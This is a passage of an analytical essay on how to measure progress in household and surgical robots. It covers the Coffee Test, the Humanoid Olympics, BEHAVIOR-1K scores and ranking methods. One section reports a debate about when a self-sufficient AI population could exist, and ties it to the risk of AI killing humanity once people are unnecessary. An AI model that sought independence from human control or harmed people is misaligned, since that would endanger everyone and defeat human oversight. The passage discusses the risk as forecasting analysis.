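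But the first success would change the economy very little, because manufacturers would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were used for research and marketing because they couldn't do much useful work. If robots became so useful that demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Even 3 million a year is only one new robot for every 333 people in a workforce of a billion. Factories take time to build, and makers of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would also have to expand, because they currently make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

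Household robots don't have to be humanoid, and they aren't needed for most jobs. The milestones are therefore better evidence of what robots can do than of how soon robots will affect employment.

### AI that could survive without people

Robots also matter because AIs would need them to survive without people. In the January post, Cotra proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population, which consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz and turn it into chips without human help. Cotra connects this milestone with the fear that AI might kill everyone, because an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would also ensure its own end.

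In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when this might happen. Cotra works at METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems. Lee writes Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never |
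| Main obstacle for robots | Probably their AI | Their hands, energy use, reliability and repair costs, as well as manufacturing at scale |
| Signs to watch | Better hands, more humanoids, better general-purpose control, more automation in the production of AI | The number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids |

Lee mostly argues from how slowly robots have spread. Six years earlier, he had watched a company's delivery robots, basically boxes on wheels, bring people lunch at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. A humanoid is far more complicated, and it has to be durable, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a person who can work for 30 years. Lee thinks that even after a fully capable prototype exists, it would take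 another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable humanoids.

Lee also doubts that companies will want to automate the last 1% of many jobs. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simple machine to the floor and pay someone to bring it parts. The remaining jobs are scattered around the world, up telephone poles, in crawl spaces and at particular mines in Chile. Some of the knowledge these jobs require isn't in textbooks. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines intact.

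Cotra replies that companies already make humanoids by the thousands, and that the robots are not very useful mainly because their AI isn't good enough. She expects people to train AI on the specialised knowledge of factory workers because it would be profitable. If they don't, a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also takes seriously a path that needs few humanoids, in which very intelligent AI directs research into tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks developing the technology might take decades.

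Lee and Cotra also discussed an intermediate stage, in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Phil's experiment was a small version of this, with one person in one flat. Lee thinks this stage could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he expects it to require tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks it's plausible that robots could do nearly all of the physical work, with only thousands of people needed for the rest.

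A robot that passed the Coffee Test would give some support to Cotra's view, because it would have coped with a place and a machine it had never seen. It would do little to change Lee's mind about repair costs. Both want to track quantities that change over years, and neither lists a one-time event among the signs to watch for. The appendectomy is even less relevant to this debate, because AI systems that outlived humanity would have no use for the ability to operate on people.

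### Brains or hands

Cotra and Lee's disagreement about robots' bodies also affects how to interpret a failure. If a robot drops the mug because it can't feel the handle, the failure may reveal little about its AI.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argues that touch matters for dexterity and describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table and takes four times as long to light one, though she can still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand. According to research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.

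Brooks then compares dexterity with speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, three areas where learning from large amounts of data has worked. In each, engineers first put the data into a suitable form. They split sound into frequency bands, arranged pixels so that neighbouring points stayed together, and divided text into words and parts of words. For speech and images, they could use existing technology for recording and transmitting information for people to hear or see. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch.

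If that comparison holds, companies that train humanoids on videos of human hands are collecting the wrong data. Brooks names Figure and Tesla as examples. He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing, because most systems learn to turn each moment's sensor readings into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

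Holson held a similar view at first, and Brooks quoted his criticisms at length. But three months later, after enough demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robots had used vision alone to put a key in a lock and spread peanut butter. Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist can show how the rubber fingers bend, how an object deforms or how a knife presses into the bread. The robot can therefore get some information about force without measuring it. Denain and Rivière also cite the company's work as an example of software making up for simple grippers.

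The match experiment offers some support for this reply, because the woman did light the match. Losing touch in her fingertips made her slow and clumsy, but she had other ways to complete the task. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's robots took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all of Holson's tasks. Lack of touch may be part of the reason, though robots also move slowly for other reasons.

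Brooks's argument is still plausible for tasks where vision gives too little information. When Scientific American asked how robots could manage without touch in tasks such as finding keys in a pocket, Holson said nobody knew yet. Better AI also can't fix a hand that is the wrong shape. Physical Intelligence didn't try to turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve, and the robot couldn't peel an orange without the forbidden tool. But solving these two problems doesn't require thousands of artificial nerve endings. A narrower gripper would help with the shirt, and using many coffee machines is much easier than peeling an orange.

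Researchers disagree about whether physical skills should count towards AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than its actuators or sensors. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) proposes a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, with human-level thinking but without human-level senses or dexterity. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that treating mental work as more important than physical work is a value judgement, and that physical tasks seem no harder to define precisely. All three positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. The Coffee Test is of little use to a company that wants to know whether an AI can design a kitchen, but it is useful to someone who needs help in the kitchen and only needs to know whether the robot can do the job, not whether the software or the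 gripper causes a failure.

Remote control also offers a way to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its AI. If a person can steer the same robot through the task, its body is good enough and any remaining failure must come from its AI. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with human operators. Understanding AI infers that Tesla's hardware could do a bartender's job but its software could not. In the Butter-Bench experiment, people steering the robot likewise did far better than any of the language models.

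This comparison is especially useful in surgery. Surgeons already remove appendixes with robots they steer, so the instruments are adequate, at least when controlled by someone who understands what the camera shows. If an autonomous robot with the same instruments can't perform the operation, the instruments are unlikely to be the cause. In a household robot, the hands are a more plausible cause of failure until someone has steered that robot through the whole task.

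### One success and a thousand

A robot could make coffee once and fail the next nine times. Even a robot that works well for a week can have faults that nobody has noticed. Understanding AI describes how robots from Agility Robotics began to fall over when they crouched after long use. Thousands of steps had flexed their circuit boards until crouching disconnected a cable, and standing up reconnected it. The Unitree G1, a popular humanoid, can work for only 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down, so it might have to stop partway through the Coffee Test.

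Self-driving cars are the usual example of how long it can take to make a technology reliable. In 2015, the head of Google's project said he was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son, who was due to get a driving licence in four and a half years, would never need one. Holson told Scientific American that Google's cars, now called Waymo, were on the roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Lee recalls that the software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when the company would reach 99.99%.

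The first success can still help in estimating when robots will be in common use. Brooks wrote in 2024, in a passage quoted by Understanding AI, that he had rarely seen technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. If household robots follow that pattern, a Coffee Test pass in 2028 would suggest that reliable coffee-making robots won't be common until the late 2030s. They could arrive sooner, since a robot that spills coffee is less dangerous than a car that runs a red light, but the pattern is a better guide than assuming that the product is ready once a robot passes the test.

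The first autonomous appendectomy would come with more evidence of reliability than the first passed coffee test, because an ethics committee would expect animal tests beforehand. A journalist can report that a robot made a good cup of coffee without asking how many attempts failed, but the committee would have a strong reason to ask.

Because permission takes time, the date of the first autonomous appendectomy is a poor measure of when the technology was ready. Two teams with identical robots might operate on their first patients five years apart because they work in different countries, or because one can't find a patient who agrees. The delay may help show how far society trusts AI, but the animal trials are a better measure of how good the AI is. The Coffee Test has a milder version of this problem. According to Understanding AI, the company 1X won't let families with young children join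 its home trials, even though it designed its robot to be light and compliant.

### Progress that a kitchen would not reveal

AI can improve greatly without getting better at making coffee. Physical Intelligence noted in December 2025 that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025) describes a widening gap between robots and AI without a body, and says that robots can't match even a toddler's dexterity.

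AI can complete longer tasks in software than in robotics. METR measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is about the most its tasks can reliably measure. Physical Intelligence's robots also succeeded about half the time in Holson's contest, but on tasks that take a person a few minutes at most. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks have little in common, but the difference between minutes and many hours is too large to dismiss.

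Forecasts for software have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Within three months, one of its forecasters moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new figures. If he is right, AI could transform programming while robots still cannot make coffee in most kitchens, and anyone relying on the Coffee Test would miss the change.

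Household robots have also progressed, but unevenly. Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. In January 2026, he published a harder set of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announcement of a solution to any of them. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) was still waiting for the first laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home. He complained that the "homes" in many videos of humanoids are film sets with wide walkways, no clutter and no people.

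AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it can't predict which problems AI will solve next. If so, the paradox is not a good reason to expect physical tasks to stay hard for a long time. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. They concentrate on tasks that are hard for only one of the two, so what is hard for people appears to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until deep learning rapidly improved it around 2012.

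The same essay warns against assuming that AI will soon master law or scientific research because it has mastered chess, where the rules are fixed. This criticism looks weaker for software after the gains of 2026, but the essay's warning about "false comfort" in robotics still seems right. Physical Intelligence offers a more useful version of the paradox, which is that physical skills are hard mainly because the web contains little data about them. If so, the difficulty could shrink quickly once companies collect enough recordings, and a long run of failures on the coffee test would be a poor guide to the following year's results.

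The Coffee Test is still a reasonable test of robots, but it is a poor definition of general intelligence, which is how several lists in the literature treat it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes it in a large sample of proposed definitions and notes that it requires a body. Under this definition, a robot that could make coffee anywhere would pass even if it couldn't add up a bill, while an AI that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't lift a mug.

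### What success and failure would show

The value of a pass as evidence depends on how much more often a capable robot would pass than a narrow one. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if capable) ÷ P(result if narrow).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a capable robot can make coffee in 80% of unfamiliar homes and a narrow one in 20%. Whether each robot passes the coffee test would depend heavily on the test's rules.

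| Test | Capable robot passes | Narrow robot passes | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home, one attempt | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| At least one success in ten homes, with failures kept quiet | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 |
| Three homes in a row | 51% | 0.8% | 64 |

If a company can try as many homes as it likes and publish only its best run, a pass is almost worthless as evidence. A pass in three homes chosen in advance would be very informative, but only about making coffee in many homes. Further tasks, such as the tea and toast, would be needed to show whether the robot had learned household chores more generally.

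A similar calculation applies if no robot passes by some deadline. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that AI will or won't be good enough by 2030 to control a robot in an unfamiliar home. If it is good enough, there might still be a 70% chance of no pass, because of poor hands, high costs or a lack of interest in the test. If it isn't, the chance of no pass might be 98%. After a failure, the probability that the AI was good enough falls from 50% to

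0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98) ≈ 42%.

That is a small change for four years of waiting, and it would be even smaller for the appendectomy. Even with capable AI, there might be a 90% chance of no autonomous appendectomy by 2030, because a team would need permission and might choose to remove gallbladders instead. Without capable AI, the chance might be 99%. If 2030 then passed without an autonomous appendectomy, the probability of capable AI would fall only from 50% to 48%.

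A robot's failure is better evidence about its AI when other explanations have been ruled out. If several well-funded teams tried the Coffee Test in a hundred homes, with robots that a person could reliably steer through the whole task, and the robots still failed in most homes, the robots' hands would be an unlikely cause. The most likely explanation would be that AI still can't handle unfamiliar physical situations, even if it does well in mathematics. For the appendectomy, the equivalent evidence would be a robot that kept failing on living pigs with instruments a surgeon could use successfully. This would reveal more about its AI than the lack of autonomous appendectomies in human patients.

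## Other ways to measure progress in robotics

A graded measure scores every attempt, so researchers can learn even from a robot that fails. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot control programs on several real robots, including the Unitree G1 humanoid. No program completed any of the humanoid's five tasks, but the programs' average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. A milestone would have recorded the same result for all of them. By repeating the same tests later, researchers can also measure how fast robots are improving, and with enough attempts they can estimate how reliable a robot is.

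### The Humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics, which he announced in September 2025, consisted of five events with three tasks each.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door | Hold a self-closing door open while going through it |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up |
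| Basic tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange |
| Slippery when wet | Wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off the robot's fingers | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson told Scientific American that he began with what robots could already do using cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch, then looked for tasks that would require more. He expected robots to do some of the list's bronze tasks within two months and the silver and gold tasks over the next six, with the hardest ones taking a year to a year and a half.

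By December 22, Physical Intelligence's robots had done ten of the 15 tasks: all six in the tool and wet-hands events, the two easier laundry tasks, the dog waste bag and the hardest door. The medals don't reflect the robots' average success rate, which was 52%, because Holson asks for only one uncut video per task. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and one success would earn it the same medal as a robot that never fails. The contest is therefore closer to a set of milestones than to a graded measure.

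The results also suggest that even an expert can't easily tell which tasks will stay hard. Holson was wrong about the need for force sensors, and Physical Intelligence found the silver-medal sandwich harder than the gold-medal key. Understanding AI reports that the company needed about eight hours of recordings, with 176 successful examples, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. When a team can collect data like this, whether the gripper can physically do a task may matter more than how hard the task looks.

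In January 2026, Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots had completed nearly all the tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected. Only three were still unclaimed, partly because a second company, Sunday Robotics, had done the sock-rolling task, according to Scientific American. Holson then set 15 harder tasks. Some require speed, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away or throwing a yo-yo. Others require strength or patience. A robot gets 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet, because Holson allows it ten times as long as a person. Commenters had complained that robots in the earlier cleaning tasks merely waved a sponge around, so a robot must now wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. Holson also said he was less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

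The medal count reached 12 by January and then stayed there for the next seven months, because Understanding AI found no solution to any of the new tasks. Companies announced better models during that time, so the flat count probably doesn't mean that progress stopped. The new list probably starts well above the level that robots had reached, and a count of completed tasks can't show progress between the two.

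### The 88% failure rate

The claim that robots fail about 88% of household tasks comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which lists among its highlights that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks". The figure comes from a test in simulated homes, with no physical robots. The test, BEHAVIOR-1K, has 1,000 activities, which researchers chose by surveying people about the chores they wanted robots to help with.

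The 12% comes from a 2025 contest that used 50 of these activities, from turning on a radio to freezing pies. Every team controlled the same simulated robot, which had two arms and a wheeled base. For each task, the organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of people steering the robot, which lasted 6.6 minutes on average. They tested each team's program on ten hidden variations of each task, with a time limit of twice the human average. The winner fully completed 12.4% of the tasks, and the other four teams that Stanford HAI lists completed between 5.2% and 11.4%.

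These results are weak evidence of what companies' best robots could do at the time. The winner and the runner-up (*Openpi Comet*, 2025) both adapted π0.5, the model Physical Intelligence had tested in real homes. The winners later wrote that their version was clearly undertrained, because it was still improving when the deadline came.

Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% with an 89.4% success rate on another benchmark, RLBench, and attributes the gap to homes being less predictable than laboratories. Ticong repeats this contrast under the heading "Great in the lab, lost in the living room". But RLBench also runs in simulation, and its tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, are much shorter. The comparison therefore mainly shows that robots do worse on long chores.

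The contest also gives partial credit, called a Q-score. A fully successful attempt scores 1, and any other attempt scores the fraction of the task's goals that the robot met. If s is the share of full successes and x is the average score of the failed attempts, then

Q = s + (1 − s)x.

The 2025 winner had a Q-score of 0.26, so x = (0.26 − 0.124) ÷ (1 − 0.124) ≈ 0.16. When its robot failed, it had usually met few of the goals.

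The contest's 2026 edition kept the 50 old tasks, added 50 new ones and cut the time limit to 1.5 times the human average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that came second. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous year's winners came ninth. Their scores in the table are for their public submission.

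| Entry | Tasks | Full success | Q-score | Average score of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Ninth place, 2026 | 100 | 27.3% | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Second place, 2026 | 100 | 41.2% | 0.62 | 0.35 |

In a year, the failure rate near the top of the contest fell from 88% to 59%, even though the robots had less time. The failed attempts also got further. Half of the tasks were new, so a fairer comparison uses only the original 50, on which *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.4%. That figure comes from self-run tests on publicly available variations, which is usually a reason for caution, but the runner-up's own tests gave 40.9%, almost the same as its official result on hidden variations.

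Part of the improvement came from general-purpose language models. Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot in 14 tasks, where its Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their own trained model. They had picked tasks on which Astra did better in their trials, so the gap exaggerates its general advantage. Language models can also be extremely slow. According to He and colleagues, another system that used Astra took more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation. Coffee in a real kitchen would go cold during such delays, because the kitchen can't be paused between commands like a simulation.

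### Comparing real robots in pairs

Researchers can't easily repeat a test on real robots, because the lighting, the camera angle and the position of every object affect the result. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) ranked control programs without making every laboratory identical. Volunteers at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. For each comparison, a central server assigned a volunteer two programs without revealing their names. The volunteer ran one after the other from nearly the same starting position, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better.

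A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles chess ratings. It gives each program an ability θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If program i's ability is 1 higher than program j's, program i should win about 73% of their comparisons. A computer finds the abilities that best fit all the recorded preferences.

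This treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions, but one volunteer might ask for an easy task and another for one that defeats both programs. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the tasks into groups and use

P(i beats j) = Σₜ νₜ σ(θᵢ + ψᵢₜ − τₜ)[1 − σ(θⱼ + ψⱼₜ − τₜ)].

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, τₜ is that group's difficulty, and ψᵢₜ is how much better or worse program i is at that group's tasks than its general ability suggests. Each term is roughly the chance that program i succeeds where program j fails. The computer estimates the groups from the preferences alone.

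To check the method, the volunteers also ran the other five programs on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The 612 paired comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from all these attempts than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

Only the differences between abilities matter in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding 5 to every program's ability θ would not change the predicted win rates, so the best program on the list could still fail most of the time. To measure progress over several years, organisers would have to keep old programs in the pool and see how often new ones beat them.

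When people care about a ranking, teams also have a reason to manipulate it. RoboArena gives volunteers one credit for each comparison they run, which they can use to have their own program tested. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered but often didn't finish the comparisons they were assigned. RoboArena's site now marks programs that have had few tests.

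Unfinished comparisons could distort the ranking even though the programs are anonymous. Teams host their own programs, so a team could notice when its server was in use. If it abandoned half of the comparisons its program was losing, a program that really wins half of the time would appear to win 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested their method against deliberate tampering.

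One solution is to pay the testers. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators, who ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts. They also tested how well the programs learned new tasks from 100 demonstrations each. The rankings on different types of robot agreed only weakly (0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). A program that is best on one robot may be mediocre on another, so a single ranking could mislead someone choosing a program for a household robot.

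### Measures from everyday use

Companies that use robots for real work can record how often people have to help them. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot using Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model ran by itself 92% of the time at a cleaning business. At that rate, people would have to help for about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

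That could mean one long breakdown or 77 interruptions of half a minute each. The interruptions would be worse for the business, since someone would have to be available all day. A useful report would therefore include the number of interventions as well as the hours of autonomous work. One of Physical Intelligence's partners uses its models to pack orders and has a "remote intervention team". The partner welcomed the newest model partly because it made the team's work less tiring.

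The time between failures depends on both reliability and speed:

hours between failures = 1 ÷ (tasks per hour × failure rate).

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that a household robot called Memo folded laundry with a 99.1% success rate. It folded 778 garments successfully, so it must have failed about seven times. At ten garments an hour, it would fail about once every 11 hours, which many families could tolerate. The same failure rate could be a nuisance in a factory. Stanford HAI reports that a humanoid from Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, or 72 an hour. At that speed, a robot with a 99.1% success rate would fail about every hour and a half. Memo's makers say that some failures appear only when the robot does the job repeatedly, so a short demonstration would probably miss them.

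Measurements from real-world use are hard to compare between companies or over time. As robots improve, a company may send them to more difficult workplaces, so interventions per hour could stay the same even though the robots have become much better.

METR's method for software, which estimates the length of task that an AI completes half of the time, could in principle work for physical tasks too. The BEHAVIOR contests provide enough data for a rough estimate. If failures arrive at a constant rate and a robot completes a share p of tasks that take a person t minutes, then it should complete half of the tasks that take

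t × ln 2 ÷ (−ln p)

minutes. This gives 2.2 minutes for the 2025 winner and 4.6 minutes for the 2026 runner-up. If the robot has to succeed 90% of the time, the 2026 figure falls to about 42 seconds. These numbers treat all tasks as if they had the average length, and they measure the time people took to steer a simulated robot, which is probably slower than doing the job by hand.

Length is also a poor guide to how hard a physical task is. Catching an egg takes about a second, but nobody had announced a robot that could do it in Holson's contest. Longer tasks are still worth measuring because they require memory. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of its actions by compressing them into text.

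### A graded Coffee Test

Suppose a robot visits 50 homes that neither it nor its makers have seen. An independent organiser chooses the homes at random from a list of volunteers' homes, so the team can't pick small, tidy flats. The robot has one hour in each home, and the clock starts at the front door. A judge gives one point for each of the eight steps that the robot completes without help. If the robot gets stuck, a person does that step, the judge records an intervention, and the robot continues with the next step.

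Letting the robot continue after it fails a step is important. In an ordinary test, a robot that can't find the coffee never gets to try brewing it, so the later steps are tested too rarely. He and colleagues mention ManiUnit, a simulation benchmark that avoids this by starting the robot partway through a task. In a real kitchen, a person can do the same by handing the robot the coffee.

The table shows invented results for two successive years.

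| Step | Homes out of 50, first year | Homes out of 50, next year |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the home | 45 | 48 |
| Find the kitchen | 44 | 47 |
| Identify the coffee maker | 40 | 46 |
| Find coffee and a filter | 20 | 35 |
| Find a mug | 38 | 44 |
| Add water | 30 | 40 |
| Load and brew | 12 | 30 |
| Pour and serve | 25 | 35 |
| Average score | 64% | 81% |
| Interventions per home | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Homes with coffee and no help | 0 | 9 |

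If the robot had to make coffee without help to pass, the first year's test would show only that it failed in every home. The graded version shows that it could usually reach the kitchen but could rarely operate the coffee machine, and that its use of the machine improved most by the following year. Notes on each home could also show whether it failed mainly with one type of coffee maker.

Reports of the average score should always include the number of homes where the robot made coffee by itself, because a robot that entered every home, found the kitchen and recognised the coffee maker would score 38% without picking anything up.

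Fifty homes are enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. If a robot makes coffee without help in 30 of them, its success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The organiser would need about 370 homes to reduce the margin to 5 points. Comparing two robots in the same homes would be more precise, because neither could benefit from easier kitchens.

The test would be affordable for a company but expensive for a university laboratory. With two engineers, one judge and one home a day, it would take 150 person-days. At $400 per person-day, labour would cost $60,000. Paying each household $200 would add $10,000, and a van, insurance and breakages might add $15,000. *It Can Think* gives a price of $25,000 for the robot used in an earlier household contest at Meta, which would bring the total to about $110,000. About 60 teams entered that contest's simulation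 stage, but the organisers tested only three in a real apartment. Nguyen and colleagues' 30 operators could provide 150 person-days in one working week if they had enough robots.

The organiser would need new homes every year, because a team could train its next robot on recordings from the old homes. The new homes might be easier, so the organiser could also test last year's robot in them. If its score also rose, easier homes would be at least part of the explanation.

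A surgical team could score appendectomies on living rabbits, or gallbladder removals on living pigs, in much the same way, but the number of interventions would depend on the surgeon. In a kitchen, the judge can let the robot drop the mug and be certain it failed, but a surgeon has to take over before the robot cuts an artery, and will sometimes interrupt a robot that was about to correct itself. A cautious surgeon would therefore record more interventions than a bold one with the same robot.
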